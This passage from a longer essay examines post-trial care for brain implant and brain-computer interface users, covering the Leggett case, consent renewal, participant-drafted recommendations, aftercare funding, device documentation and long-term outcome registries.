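Doerr's case also lacked an agreed name. The *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that neurologist Michael Okun's group reviewed 734 articles and found only seven relevant to the abandonment of neurological devices. The group then worked with others on a definition. Under it, abandonment includes failing to provide basic elements of consent, failing to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support during the device's labelled lifetime, and failing to deal with immediate needs that could make the device unsafe or ineffective. Doerr's experience seems to fit. But the definition doesn't oblige anyone to pay, and tying support to the labelled lifetime gives makers a reason to shorten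 that lifetime on the label.

### The seizure-warning implant

The New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes Rita Leggett, who had lived with epilepsy since birth when she joined a trial in Melbourne in 2010. A surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes across the surface of her brain and wired it to a transmitter in her chest. Researchers fitted an algorithm to the electrical patterns of her seizures. About 15 minutes before a predicted seizure, a portable unit showed a red light, which gave her time to take medication. She had no seizures while she had the device.

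In 2013 NeuroVista, the company behind the trial, ran out of money after spending $70 million on the technology and the study. Leggett's neurologist told her that the implant would have to come out. The doctors let her keep it as long as possible, but the company would no longer be there to help if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected. She received no counselling after the trial. Six years after the removal, she wept when the journalist asked about it.

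Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, call the removal "non-voluntary" when discussing "Patient R", who is evidently Leggett. An adult who can make her own decisions can normally refuse surgery, so in principle Leggett might have kept the hardware. But it would eventually have stopped warning her, and she would still have carried the risk of infection. Her doctors had good medical reasons to want it out. She wanted the implant and somebody to look after it, which was no longer available once NeuroVista had closed.

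Other participants felt differently. The device worked very well for three of the ten who completed the trial. For Hannah Galvin, it correctly flagged up to a hundred tiny seizures a day. She hated the constant warnings, became depressed and was very relieved when surgeons removed it. A rule requiring every participant to keep the implant would have been as bad for her as compulsory removal was for Leggett.

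Gilbert, Ienca and Cook's *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) presents Leggett's case as a possible human-rights issue, because the removal took away abilities she had gained with the device. Zhao and Lin make a narrower argument about consent. They separate two questions:

1. Did the participant validly agree, before surgery, to later removal?
2. Does that agreement still settle the matter once she has lived with the device for years?

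Zhao and Lin think the answer can be yes to the first question and no to the second. Before surgery she can't know what it is like to depend on the device and then lose it. One objection is that people often bind their future selves, for instance through advance directives about medical care. Zhao and Lin reply that doctors don't normally enforce a directive against a competent patient who has changed her mind.

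They therefore want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals, and ethics committees to keep reviewing studies while people have implants. Leaving a study should not count as agreeing to removal. They also point to a price list in China's Hubei province, which sets the price of removing an invasive BCI at 3,139 yuan. They argue that, without a matching route for people who want to keep their implants, the list may encourage hospitals to remove them.

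This is a good argument for asking Leggett for her consent again, but her renewed consent could not have made a bankrupt company provide a new battery.

Change has been slow and has come mostly through guidance. In Australia, *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research* (Higgins, Blakely and colleagues, 2026) sets out 11 recommendations from a panel of 24 experts. Under these recommendations, ethics committees must ensure that participants aren't unduly pressured to accept removal when it is optional or clinically advised. Participants should also learn before surgery whether the trial will pay for removal, and for how long. As far as the researchers knew, however, nobody on the panel had used a neural implant.

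### Recommendations from trial participants

The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) starts from that missing experience. The coalition is an online forum led by people who have taken part in trials of implanted BCIs. Its founder, Ian Burkhart, tested an implant for hand control, which stayed in his brain for seven and a half years.

Members met in facilitated Zoom discussions between October 2025 and October 2026. Burkhart developed the project with two Canadian professors, the sociologist Amanda van Beinum and the legal scholar Jennifer Chandler. The academics organised the discussions and helped draft the text, which was based mainly on the participants' own judgements. Version 1.0, dated 10 November 2026, covers 13 areas in roughly the order a trial participant would meet them, including access to information, eligibility, informed consent, compensation, brain data and care after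 the trial.

Some requests concern the time before candidates sign up for a trial. Candidates should get help judging its surgical support, financial protections, data practices and plans for after it ends, as well as contact details for other participants. Leggett had never spoken to the other patients in her trial, so she had nobody to compare experiences with when it ended. The coalition adds that health professionals should not withhold information about a trial because they have doubts about it, and sharing that information does not amount to recommending the trial.

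Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the coalition wants brain recordings treated as the participant's personal information. Participants should be able to see their recordings whenever they want, and no embargo or nondisclosure agreement should stop them from sharing the data with their own doctors. Access to the recordings would also help with aftercare, because a neurologist who takes over an unfamiliar implant needs to know how it has worked so far.

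Under the recommendations, researchers should also recognise and compensate participants. Burkhart went to the laboratory two or three days a week for four hours at a time, which he described as easily a part-time job. After a trial, researchers should commit to maintaining the device for a reasonable period. The value of that commitment will depend largely on how long the period is and who pays.

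The coalition calls its document a first step and wants the field to adopt a binding code of practice, which would help ethics committees, funders and regulators oversee trials. Until then, it asks research teams to turn the recommendations into written plans with named responsibilities, timelines and funding commitments, and Leggett's case suggests that the funding commitments matter most.

People who join a coalition may not be typical of implant users. Frederic Gilbert, the philosopher who interviewed Leggett, has noticed that he sometimes stops hearing from patients with poor results. The coalition acknowledges that other perspectives are still emerging and plans to revise the text as it hears them.

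### Who pays for aftercare

The United States has no uniform requirement to provide any services after an implant study, according to *What happens after a neural implant study*. Some former participants continue to get batteries and software updates, some have their implants removed, and others live with a deactivated device in their heads.

Higgins and colleagues suggest that regulators consider a central fund to help with maintenance and repair where public health care doesn't cover them. If ten people receive implants in a trial and supporting each one costs $20,000 a year, ten years of support costs $2 million. Requiring the sponsors of 20 such trials to each set that sum aside in advance would tie up $40 million. If a quarter of the sponsors eventually failed, a shared fund that paid only for their trials would need $10 million (5 × $2 million), or $500,000 from each of the 20 trials.

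The fund would need an extra reserve because a fall in investment could force many start-ups to close at once. Companies might also plan less carefully for their own participants if they could rely on the fund, so contributions should probably be higher for sponsors without a credible plan.

Money wouldn't solve every problem, because sometimes only one or two engineers know how to program an experimental device, and they retire or move away. Higgins and colleagues add that researchers who keep helping former participants may not be paid for it, and may lose their insurance cover once the trial closes. One engineer's salary is also much easier to justify for 350 users than for ten.

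Sponsors worry about cost and delay. When Australia's regulator planned a fuller pre-trial review for more devices, an industry group warned that higher costs and longer waits could reduce the number of first-in-human studies there. The objection was to trial approval in general, but it would also apply to a compulsory aftercare fund. Higgins and colleagues accept that commercial pressure can make promises of long-term support unrealistic, but one panellist said large device companies had already made many of these arrangements part of their standard procedures. The burden would fall hardest on start-ups and university teams, which are also the sponsors most likely to disappear.

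*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review, found 100 publications on removing neural devices, only two of which were economic evaluations.

### Documents and updates

If a company closes, another engineer can maintain its implants only with the right technical documents. Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) calls for openness by default, so that outsiders can audit BCIs and users can control them. The foundation also wants makers held responsible for harm regardless of intent. That would help against a company that still exists, but a bankrupt one may have no money left for compensation.

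Open Knowledge Foundation's *Understanding the BCI stack* (2026) reports that developers from two BCI makers, OpenBCI and g.tec, were more selective at the foundation's online summit in July 2026. They thought openness should vary from one layer of the technology to another. That seems right, since publishing the dimensions of a plug is harmless but publishing the commands that change a stimulator's current could help an attacker. A company could instead deposit the sensitive documents with an independent body, which would release them to hospitals if support ended. The hospitals would still need parts, and insurance for the repairs.

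Requiring consent to updates does not ensure that updates are provided. Doerr wanted an update that never came, and neither the European Charter's opt-in nor the FDA's change control plans would have helped.

Letting users refuse updates also makes more work for the company. If users could stay on any of five versions, the company would have to test each security fix on all five. It could reasonably limit the choice to the current version and the one before, as long as it told users when it would stop supporting the older one.

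### Finding out what happens over the years

All these remedies depend on knowing what happens to people with implants, and there is little evidence about that. Xing and colleagues cite a count of only 67 people with implants in long-term BCI trials between 1998 and 2023. Of 112 studies of BCIs for movement, 17.9% assessed clinical outcomes. In a trial of a device that sits in a vein in the brain, scans of four people after a year showed no clots in that vein. This is encouraging, but even if the true risk were 53%, scans of four people would show no clots about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

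Published reports also tend to stop too early. Xing and colleagues observe that readers learn little from the last successful demonstration about what followed. They want a record of what finally happened to every implant, including whether the user recovered its use, had it removed, kept it inactive or lost support. A registry could collect these records and alert regulators when a sponsor's former participants start to lose their devices. It would need strong privacy rules because people in such a small group are easy to identify. Xing and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinics can manage the extra paperwork.

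The record should also include the dates of each software version. Suppose a speech decoder fails three times in 300 days, and then three times in the first 60 days after an update. The average over the whole period is one failure every 60 days, but the date of the update lets the user see that the rate rose from one every 100 days to one every 20, which is good reason to ask for the old version back.

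Some losses have no obvious repair. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht who used a fully implanted BCI at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, it was her only way to start communicating. Her use declined after about the sixth year and ended seven and a half years after the surgery, when her control became unreliable. Researchers identified no technical malfunction, so a repair fund or spare parts might not have helped. She needed another way to communicate before she lost this one. Xing and colleagues propose that clinicians document an effective fallback before implanting a device. Clinicians would need to retest it every year or so, because someone who can use a method at the time of surgery may be unable to use it seven years later.
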